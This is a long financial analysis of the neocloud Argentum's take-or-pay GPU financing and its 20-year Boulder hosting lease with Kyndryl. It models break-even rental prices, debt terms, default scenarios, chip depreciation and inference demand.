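Sobko says Argentum doesn't buy GPUs until a customer has signed for them. According to SiliconANGLE's April article, the customer first signs a multi-year contract at a fixed price per GPU. The contract is take-or-pay, so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Customers often pay 15 to 25 percent in advance. Argentum then borrows most or all of the remaining money it needs against the GPUs and the contract.

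A young company could sign for billions of dollars of equipment with little money of its own if customers prepay and lenders cover most of the rest. As an illustration, suppose a cluster costs $100 million and a customer agrees to pay $150 million to use it for four years. A 20 percent prepayment brings in $30 million and lenders provide $65 million, so Argentum has to supply only $5 million. The customer's remaining payments are $30 million a year. Repaying the loan over four years at 9 percent takes about $20 million of that, which leaves $10 million a year for hosting, staff and profit.

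The method can also help data center owners. Sobko said in July that Argentum brings developers cash upfront, and that this can cut construction time from 12 or 18 months to a few months. Argentum may have offered Kyndryl money toward the Boulder refit on the same basis.

These loans can appeal to lenders because lenders have the first claim on the hardware, and the contract should repay them before the chips lose most of their value. Supporters compare this to financing a power plant, whose developer can borrow heavily once a utility has agreed to buy the electricity. Argentum's approach is also more cautious than buying thousands of GPUs before finding customers.

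Such loans have existed for several years. Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips* described the neocloud CoreWeave's August 2023 loan as an unusual use of Nvidia's H100 chips. Magnetar Capital and Blackstone led the lending, and BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle took part. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that QumulusAI, a smaller neocloud, closed a $500 million facility in October of last year. That debt was nonrecourse, so the lenders can take the collateral but generally can't pursue the borrower for any shortfall.

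The comparison with power plants is limited because a plant can run for decades, while chips lose value much sooner. The two protections, take-or-pay contracts and the GPUs' resale value, can also fail together. If demand for AI computing falls, startups with take-or-pay contracts may run out of money and stop paying just as the GPUs become hard to resell.

The method also does little to cover a 20-year lease. If a customer signed for the Boulder cluster for five years, its contract could support the chip loan, but no customer contract would cover the other 15 years of hosting, which would cost $472.5 million if payments are equal. Argentum would need to find new customers and buy new chips several times.

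### The $5 billion loan

Sriram said the October talks were with a major private credit firm, a type of lender that uses money from investment funds instead of deposits. One of the two sources said the money would buy more chips for Poland. Neither Argentum nor a lender appears to have announced that the loan has closed.

Even if it closes, it may not help Boulder. A full cluster of about 5,000 GPUs there would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Argentum hasn't disclosed how it is paying for the machines it is already installing. Super Micro may be supplying them on credit, or a customer may have paid in advance.

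Nearly all startups lack investment-grade ratings, including some that are healthy businesses. But lenders will charge more for loans that depend on payments from such customers. Each percentage point of interest on $5 billion costs $50 million a year, more than the $31.5 million that Argentum will pay Kyndryl in an average year.

### What other neoclouds can borrow

Credit for neoclouds tightened during the autumn, though it did not disappear. The strongest borrowers were still raising billions.

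| Borrower | Amount | What supports the loan | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, August 2023 | $2.3 billion | Nvidia chips | Led by Magnetar and Blackstone |
| Nebius, July 2026 | $775 million | Working GPUs and customer contracts | 2.5 points above a benchmark rate, due in 2030 |
| Lambda, August 2026 | About $1 billion | Chips that Microsoft will lease | Private debt |
| Nebius, October 2026 | $3.5 billion | Not stated | 364 days, from Citi |
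| SpaceX, October 2026 | $40 billion | Chips and an investment-grade company | From an affiliate of Apollo |
| Argentum, October 2026 | $5 billion, in talks | Chips leased to customers without investment-grade ratings | Undisclosed |

Nebius, Europe's largest neocloud, got good terms in July. *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a rate of 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans in dollars. Assuming SOFR is 3.5 percent, Nebius would pay 6 percent. But its GPUs were already installed and working, so the lenders did not have to worry about construction delays.

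Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* that Lambda's chips were for Microsoft. This gave Lambda a different advantage, since its lenders could look to one of the world's most creditworthy companies for repayment.

By October even Nebius was borrowing for less than a year. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes Nebius's Citi loan as a bridge, a short loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. That debt would usually be high-yield bonds, which companies with weaker credit sell to investors, but new sales were on hold ahead of the US midterm elections. The difficulty may therefore have been partly temporary, but a company that depends on bridge loans can still fail if the bond market has not reopened when they come due.

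On October 25, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and he predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. SpaceX secured its $40 billion loan the next day, which Musk attributed to the company's credit rating and its revenue from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. Musk has an interest in portraying weaker competitors as doomed, and Nebius had just shown that a neocloud could still borrow. But Argentum closely matches the companies he described, since it has no known income from outside AI data centers.

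Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view and calls demand from neoclouds "off the charts". He also has a financial interest in that demand, because Nvidia sells chips to these companies. Nvidia's exposure to neoclouds is more than $170 billion, according to The Information, as cited in *Huang* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia was also in talks to support Firmus, whose attempt to list on the stock market had failed. Smaller neoclouds could still raise money, as Wheatley (2026) reported at the end of September in *On-demand GPU infrastructure startup GMI Cloud raises $263M to fuel global expansion*.

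Both men could be right, because customers may want far more GPUs than neoclouds can supply while lenders refuse to finance the purchases. Sobko said much the same in July, when he described plenty of power but a shortage of capital. Argentum hopes to profit from that shortage by being better at raising money than its rivals. If it can't raise the money, its contracts are worth little, because it has no machines to earn the revenue.

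### If Argentum stops paying

If Argentum defaulted, it would probably be because a customer had stopped paying. In the earlier example, if the customer stopped paying after one year, Argentum would still owe about $51 million on the loan, as well as rent. The lenders would lose money if the GPUs sold for less than about half their original price, before counting the costs of the sale.

The lenders normally have the first right to take and sell the chips. Before lending, they often ask the building's operator to sign an agreement that lets them enter the data hall and ranks their claim on the servers ahead of any claim by the operator. Kyndryl therefore probably can't count on selling the servers to recover unpaid rent. If Argentum filed for bankruptcy, a court order would temporarily stop both the lenders and Kyndryl from enforcing their claims without the court's permission.

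Lenders might prefer to leave the GPUs where they are, already connected and cooled, so that they can earn money at once instead of losing value every month in a warehouse. The lenders could pay Kyndryl's hosting charges and bring in another neocloud to run the machines. Kyndryl would then keep its income for as long as the chips were worth running, which might be only a few years.

If the agreement is a property lease and Argentum filed for bankruptcy, US law would give it 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease, and a judge could add another 90. Argentum would have to pay rent during that time, and to keep the lease it would also have to make up any missed payments. If it gave up the lease, Kyndryl could claim the unpaid rent and a limited amount for the remaining years.

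Bankruptcy law caps Kyndryl's claim for future rent at the greater of one year's rent or 15 percent of what remains, up to three years' rent. If Argentum failed after five years of equal payments, Kyndryl could claim only about $71 million of the remaining $472.5 million. It would then share whatever money was left with other unsecured creditors, including customers who had paid in advance. If they recovered 20 cents on the dollar, Kyndryl would get about $14 million.

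The cap applies to property leases, so Kyndryl might be able to claim more under a service contract. But it would recover little from a company with few assets, even with a larger claim. If Argentum signed through a special-purpose vehicle, Kyndryl might have no claim on the parent company.

Kyndryl's main protection is that it would get the hall back, with any new electrical and cooling equipment, and could rent it to someone else. If Argentum's payments rise by 3 percent a year, it will owe about $226 per kilowatt per month in the sixth year. A new tenant paying $169, this year's estimated market rate for a site of this size, would pay Kyndryl $6.8 million a year less. A year with no tenant would cost Kyndryl about $27 million.

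The rent Kyndryl could get from a new tenant would depend on why Argentum had failed. If Argentum had run its business badly in a strong market, another neocloud might take the space quickly. If dozens of neoclouds had failed together, as Musk predicts, Kyndryl would be looking for a tenant alongside many other landlords. Kyndryl's old IT customers could use the hall, but few would need so much power.

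### Leases with a guarantor

Some landlords avoid most of this risk by getting a financially stronger company to guarantee the tenant's payments. In August 2025 TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner moving into AI hosting, announced two 10-year agreements with Fluidstack, worth about $3.7 billion, for more than 200 megawatts in New York State. Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations if Fluidstack failed to pay, and received the right to buy about 8 percent of TeraWulf's shares.

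Google's guarantee made it much easier for TeraWulf to borrow, because lenders could rely on Google for nearly half of the rent. The bankruptcy cap on a landlord's claim generally doesn't protect a guarantor that is still solvent, so a guarantee can be worth far more than a claim against the failed tenant. Fluidstack pays much less than Argentum, about $1.85 million per megawatt-year compared with $3.15 million. The guarantee may be part of the reason, although TeraWulf's site is also about 20 times larger.

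Nvidia offers neoclouds a related kind of support. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) describes a program in which Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue from its GPUs and takes a share of anything above it. The neocloud can still rent the GPUs to anyone. The guarantee protects chip lenders more directly than landlords, but it also makes the neocloud less likely to miss its rent.

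Argentum has announced no guarantee, deposit or letter of credit for Boulder. A guarantee proportional to Google's would cover about $306 million of the $630 million. Super Micro would be an obvious company to ask for one, since it already backs Argentum and probably hopes to sell it more servers. A deposit or letter of credit covering two years' rent would be $63 million, enough to cover a long search for another tenant but only a tenth of what Argentum has promised to pay.

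## Whether chip rental can pay for a 20-year commitment

Without a guarantor, Kyndryl's rent depends on what Argentum earns from its GPUs. At late-2026 prices, a full hall in Boulder should earn enough to pay for hosting and the first set of chips. But those chips will probably last about five years. Argentum would then have to buy new ones, borrow again and find new customers, perhaps three times before 2046.

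### The break-even condition

A GPU cluster breaks even when its rental income equals its costs:

GPUs × hours in the year × share of hours rented × price per GPU-hour = hosting + chip depreciation + interest + other costs

Argentum can probably run 5,000 GPUs on 10 megawatts, which gives it 43.8 million GPU-hours a year to sell. Hosting costs $31.5 million a year, or $0.72 per rented GPU-hour if customers rent every hour and $1.03 if they rent 70 percent of the hours.

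The chips cost more than the hosting. In June the Financial Times put the usual US retail price of a DGX B300, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, at about $400,000, according to *#B300 新聞*, a page on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. That is $50,000 per GPU, or $250 million for 5,000. Networking, storage and installation might add a fifth, which would bring the cluster to $300 million.

A second source, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), estimates in *Adding It Up* that the full cost of AI capacity is $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year over five years, or $43 million to $57 million in total. Subtracting CBRE's $14 million to $16 million for the building leaves $27 million to $43 million per megawatt, or $270 million to $430 million for 10 megawatts. The $300 million estimate is near the bottom of that range, so it may be a little low.

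The table assumes that the chips are worth nothing after five years and that Argentum borrows the full $300 million at 9 percent, repaying equal amounts of principal each year. It also assumes that Argentum pays for its own electricity, at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, and that the data center has a PUE of 1.3. The last cost, for staff, software, repairs and insurance, is a guess.

| Cost | Millions of dollars a year | Per GPU-hour, all hours rented | Per GPU-hour, 70 percent rented |
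|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 31.5 | $0.72 | $1.03 |
| Chip depreciation | 60.0 | $1.37 | $1.96 |
| Interest, five-year average | 16.2 | $0.37 | $0.53 |
| Electricity | 6.8 | $0.16 | $0.22 |
| Staff, software, repairs and insurance | 10.0 | $0.23 | $0.33 |
| Total | 124.5 | $2.84 | $4.06 |

(The hourly figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

Depreciation makes up nearly half of the total cost and hosting a quarter. Interest is the least certain of the large costs. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7 percent interest on 96 percent of its debt, mostly because its customers have strong credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16 percent. At 15 percent, Argentum's break-even price would rise by about $0.25 per GPU-hour, assuming every hour is rented.

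### What a B300 rents for

Short-term prices are far above the break-even level. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for November 28:

| GPU | Implied price per GPU-hour | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7 percent |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7 percent |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7 percent |
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1 percent |

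The B200 and B300 are both from the Blackwell generation. The H100 and H200 are from the previous one, Hopper, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

At $10.85 per chip an hour, a fully rented Boulder site would bring in $475 million a year, nearly four times its costs. Cloud companies can recover the cost of a chip in about nine months at current rents, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market summary. That is consistent with the summary's B200 rent of $8.92 an hour, which would bring in about $58,600 per chip over nine months, before hosting and other costs.

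Argentum probably can't count on getting $10.85 for 5,000 GPUs. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* points out that two of the main price trackers, Silicon Data and Ornn, lack access to the largest buyers' contracts and rely on the more volatile short-term prices of smaller neoclouds. Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that the median advertised price of an H100 in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in transactions. The H200 is mainly an H100 with more memory, so an H200 price more than twice as high suggests either thin trading or an acute shortage of that model.

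The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found that the B200's rental price on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. The March price would not have covered Argentum's costs even with every GPU rented.

Long contracts are a better guide because Argentum signs customers for several years at a fixed price. Cape Fear Advisors compiled figures for income per megawatt from several such contracts. These can be roughly converted to income per GPU-hour, since a megawatt provides 4.38 million GPU-hours a year at 500 GPUs per megawatt, the density estimated for Boulder.

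| Contract | Income per megawatt a year | Equivalent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | About $40 million | $9.13 |
| IREN, recent three-year contracts | Over $20 million | Over $4.57 |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million | $4.16 to $4.27 |
| Nscale, average | $13.45 million | $3.07 |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $2.21 |

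These contracts cover various chips, and some megawatt figures may include cooling, so the hourly prices are approximate. Still, a customer who commits for five years clearly pays between a quarter and a half as much per hour as one who commits for a few months. IREN's price for Microsoft would be too low for Argentum, though IREN has its own sites and doesn't pay a landlord such as Kyndryl.

The closest match to Boulder is a five-year, $1.5 billion contract for about 9,200 B300s at Axe Compute, another GPU rental company. That works out to $3.72 per GPU-hour if the customer pays for every hour. Argentum would need to rent out 76 percent of its GPU-hours at that price to break even.

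IBM's inference cluster for Together AI also uses B300 systems. BNN Bloomberg's *IBM, Together AI ink $240 million deal for Nvidia-powered AI inference cluster* (2026) puts the deal at $240 million over several years but doesn't give an hourly price, the number of GPUs or the exact term. At $3.72 per GPU-hour, $240 million would buy 64.5 million GPU-hours, enough for about 2,450 GPUs for three years or 1,470 for five. To fill Boulder, Argentum would need two customers of that size on three-year contracts, or three to four on five-year contracts. IBM's price may include other cloud services, which would mean the cluster is smaller.

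### Three cases for the first set of chips

Each case below covers five years and starts from $3.72 per GPU-hour. Low use has two rows because the result depends heavily on whether Argentum has already bought the GPUs that customers don't rent.

| Case | Income | Costs | Result | Cost that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady price, 90 percent of hours rented | $733 million | $622 million | $111 million profit | Chips |
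| Price falls 35 percent a year, 90 percent rented | $370 million | $622 million | $252 million loss | Chip loan, then hosting |
| Steady price, half of hours rented | $407 million | $622 million | $215 million loss | Chips |
| Steady price, all hours rented, but only 2,500 GPUs installed | $407 million | $415 million | $8 million loss | Hosting |

If chip rental prices hold steady, Argentum would make about $22 million a year. That profit would disappear if the cluster cost 29 percent more ($387 million instead of $300 million) or if hosting costs rose by 70 percent. The price of the servers therefore matters more than the rent Argentum negotiated with Kyndryl, and a discount from Super Micro could be worth more than a lower rent. Borrowing at 15 percent would halve the profit.

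The steep 35 percent annual decline is based on the H100's price history. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an average market price of $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in November 2025. If the B300's price fell as quickly from $3.72, Argentum could make its loan payments in the first year but not in the second, when it would have $47 million left after running costs and owe $82 million. In the fourth year, its income of $40 million wouldn't cover the $48 million needed for hosting, electricity and staff, about two-thirds of which is for hosting.

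This case may be too pessimistic, because SemiAnalysis gives extra weight in that average to large cloud companies, whose prices started high. The midpoint of its range for one-year H100 contracts fell about 21 percent a year between early 2023 and October 2025. At that rate, Argentum would lose about $139 million over five years instead of $252 million.

The starting price matters just as much. If prices fell 35 percent a year, Argentum would break even by charging $6.25 per GPU-hour in the first year. If it could rent out the whole cluster at $10.85 per GPU-hour in the first year, it would take in nearly $1.1 billion over five years at the same rate of decline. Argentum can choose short contracts, which bring in much more money now, or five-year contracts, which protect it and its lenders if prices fall. Lenders will generally prefer the long contracts, and a company with few assets may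 have to agree to them even if short contracts would earn more.

Chip rental prices had started to fall by the time Argentum announced the Boulder deal. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 dropped 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SemiAnalysis attributed the drop to new supply, not weak demand. For most of 2026, suppliers had locked nearly all new chips into five-year contracts, leaving few for customers who wanted shorter terms.

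Argentum will compete with a large new supply of rental chips. An Nvidia program with partners such as Firmus and SharonAI is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental. Another 300 megawatts or so, previously rented by overseas customers, needs new tenants because of new US export rules. Boulder's 10 megawatts is about a quarter of 1 percent of that total, so Argentum will have to accept the market price.

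Musk replied that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast networks, and falling mainly for those with fewer than 5,000 GPUs and slower connections. Boulder is likely to have between 3,800 and 5,000 GPUs, which puts it at or below that threshold. Musk rents out large clusters himself, so he has a reason to say this. But his claim is plausible, because a company training a large model needs thousands of GPUs in one place and has few sellers to choose from, while many neoclouds can offer a small cluster for inference.

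The two low-use rows show the same income, but the loss is much smaller if Argentum waits for customers before buying servers. Its policy of signing customers first therefore protects it against idle chips but not against paying for empty space. With 2,500 GPUs, hosting costs $1.44 per GPU-hour, and Argentum can't return the unused half of the space to Kyndryl unless its contract allows it.

A long contract doesn't guarantee that the chips stay in use, because the customer can fail or renegotiate. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who believe some AI startups have committed to more computing than they can use. A customer that rents out spare servers still has to pay Argentum, but also competes with it for new customers.

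Even the largest AI companies change their plans. In late November Anthropic was returning chips it had rented from SpaceX, and SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 per GPU-hour, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The contracts let a customer leave with 90 days' notice after an initial period. Within days, however, Musk was offering to rent other companies' inference capacity, if it was already running, so that SpaceX could keep one of its own data centers for training. He asked for GB300s, but Argentum is installing B300s.

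GPUs were hard to rent in the spring. SemiAnalysis lists the H100 as sold out for on-demand use from February to April, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* compares the search for a cluster to buying drugs. A neocloud with working machines would have had little trouble renting them out then. The market changed between April and November, a period of about seven months, which is much less time than most data center projects need.

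### Several sets of chips in one building

Companies usually spread the purchase cost of GPUs over four to six years in their accounts. Argentum's hosting agreement will outlast several sets of chips.

If Argentum replaces its GPUs every five years, it will need four sets by 2046. At $300 million each, they would cost $1.2 billion, nearly twice the $630 million for hosting. A six-year cycle would also take four sets, with the last used for only two years, and a four-year cycle would take five. The actual cost could be very different, since nobody knows what a megawatt of AI hardware will cost in 2036.

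Argentum may have to decide early whether to replace its first chips. Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in large quantities by November, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). The Blackwell B300s that Argentum is installing in Boulder are therefore no longer the newest chips. This may not matter to customers who want low-priced inference, and older servers can be cheaper to buy. But Argentum has one year less to rent out the B300s as leading chips than if it had installed them in 2025.

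Each new set of chips carries the same risks as the first and may add the cost of another refit. For example, if Argentum had an 80 percent chance of managing each of the three replacements, its chance of managing all three would be 51 percent. The odds might improve as Argentum gained experience and a credit history, or worsen if neoclouds became a low-margin business.

Replacing the chips also takes time. Hosting costs $2.6 million a month on average, so if Argentum emptied and refilled the whole hall over three months, it would pay $7.9 million in hosting fees before any new income arrived. It could reduce this cost by replacing one row at a time.

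If hosting payments rose 3 percent a year, they would average $24.9 million a year in the first five years and $38.8 million in the last five, making it harder for later sets of GPUs to cover their costs. Future GPUs will probably each use more power, so fewer may fit within 10 megawatts and each would have to earn more, but Argentum's ability to cover the payments depends on income per megawatt. Its first set would need to bring in about $11.8 million per megawatt a year. The last set would need about $13.2 million if other costs stayed the same.

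A very profitable first set of GPUs could pay for much of the remaining hosting. If Argentum rented them at $10.85 in the first year and prices then fell by 35 percent annually, it would earn a profit of about $458 million over five years, close to the $472.5 million of hosting that would remain if payments were equal. But Argentum is trying to grow quickly, so it would probably spend the profit on other sites unless Kyndryl or a lender required it to hold the money in reserve.

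### How long GPUs keep their value

The cases above assume that B300s are worthless after five years, which may be too pessimistic given recent prices. On Nvidia's November earnings call, chief financial officer Colette Kress said customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网. Prices for one-year H100 contracts also rose, from $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026.

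Those older chips would cover their running costs even at Boulder's prices. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. At Argentum's average rate, hosting it would cost $0.54 an hour and electricity another $0.12. Customers paid $2.74 an hour in October, so a company that had finished paying for its H100s would have about $2 an hour left for staff, repairs and profit.

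If B300s last as long, Argentum could keep them for seven or eight years and buy three sets instead of four. Spreading the $300 million over seven years would also reduce depreciation to $42.9 million a year, which would lower the break-even price by $0.39 per GPU-hour if every hour were rented.

There is also good evidence for a shorter life. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range of rental prices for one-year H100 contracts fell by 44 percent between early 2023 and October 2025. Anyone who bought H100s in 2023 and had to find new customers in late 2025 faced those lower prices. Prices recovered in 2026, but during a severe shortage, when almost any working chip is valuable. The recovery is therefore little evidence of what a five-year-old chip would earn in a market with enough new ones.

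Rental prices rose less for longer contracts, which also suggests that buyers don't expect the shortage to last. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that the B200's short-term price rose 28 percent between May and November, while prices rose 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month ones. B200 prices also rose more than those of older chips such as the H100.

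Kress's figures also warrant some caution, because Nvidia sells more chips if lenders believe that old ones hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the best renewals.

A chip can also become uneconomic while it still makes money. Boulder has a fixed amount of power, so each old GPU uses power that could run a new one. At the late-November prices, an H100 brings in about $2 an hour for each kilowatt it uses, while a B300 brings in about $4.50 after purchase and interest costs. An operator with a full hall of H100s should replace them if it can actually rent out B300s at that price. But at the long-contract price of $3.72, a B300 brings in only about $1 per kilowatt after those costs, and the operator should keep the old chips running.

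This is why both sides of the dispute can point to real cases. In a shortage, owners can still rent out old chips, but new ones may earn so much that replacing the old ones is still worthwhile. When supply catches up, owners gain less from replacing old chips, but the rent on those chips also falls. I expect the B300s to keep working in Boulder for more than five years, at a rent well below the first contract's, but a lender would be unwise to count on that.

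### Whether demand for inference will hold up

Argentum depends on inference customers wanting more and more computing for 20 years. Most indicators still suggest they will. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110 percent from a year earlier, but that reflects how many chips companies are buying and doesn't measure how much inference they sell.

GMI Cloud, a neocloud more comparable to Argentum, processes about 4 trillion tokens a week on its inference platform, according to Dina (2026) in *GMI Cloud raises $668m to expand AI compute*. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes. GMI's contracted annual revenue has grown more than ninefold since the end of 2025, to over $600 million, while revenue from machines already in use has grown more than 4.5 times. This gap suggests that much of the contracted capacity was not yet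 running.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

This could hurt companies that rent out GPUs. If the same answer takes a thirteenth of the computing a year later, and people ask for the same number of answers, demand for GPU-hours falls by 92 percent. The number of answers would have to grow 13-fold every year to keep that demand level.

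But the 13-fold figure applies to a fixed level of ability, and customers rarely stay at one level. Many move to better models or give models longer tasks, such as writing and testing a whole program, which can take thousands of times more tokens than answering a question. Some of the fall in cost may also come from lower margins at AI companies, which doesn't reduce the computing needed.

In the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency leads to higher total use. This seems to describe AI use quite well, but not necessarily AI spending. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token use has surged while growth in AI spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest, because cheap models can now do much of the work.

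Both trends hurt Argentum's customers. Nvidia reported that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60 percent since the chip's launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news item. After a 60 percent price cut, an inference company must sell 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Unless better software or smaller models raise each GPU's output by the same factor, the company has to rent more GPUs at a higher price, and it may eventually be unable to pay for them.

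The effect on older chips depends on where the savings come from:

- Better software and smaller models help old chips. A B300 that can serve twice as many customers is worth more to an inference company, which may then pay a higher rent for it. Companies that switch to small, cheap models also have less need for the newest hardware.

- Better chips hurt old ones. Suppose a future GPU produces five times as many tokens per kilowatt as a B300. If there are enough of the new chips to meet demand, competition will push the price of tokens toward their cost on the new hardware. A B300 would then earn about a fifth as much for each kilowatt, even if it worked as well as on its first day.

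The second effect is weaker while new chips are scarce, because customers still need the old ones and token prices have to cover the cost of running them. It would become much stronger if suppliers overbuilt. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late November, and 中财网 reported signs that token use was growing more slowly. It also reported that Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, so some of the current demand for chips depends on Nvidia's financial backing.

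中财网 also raised the possibility that chip makers will produce more GPUs than data centers can install. In that case, servers would become cheaper while halls with power stayed scarce. Argentum would pay less for its second set of chips, and its Boulder site could still be worth the rent. Too many GPUs already installed and running would be much worse for Argentum, since GPU rental prices would fall while its payments to Kyndryl stayed the same.
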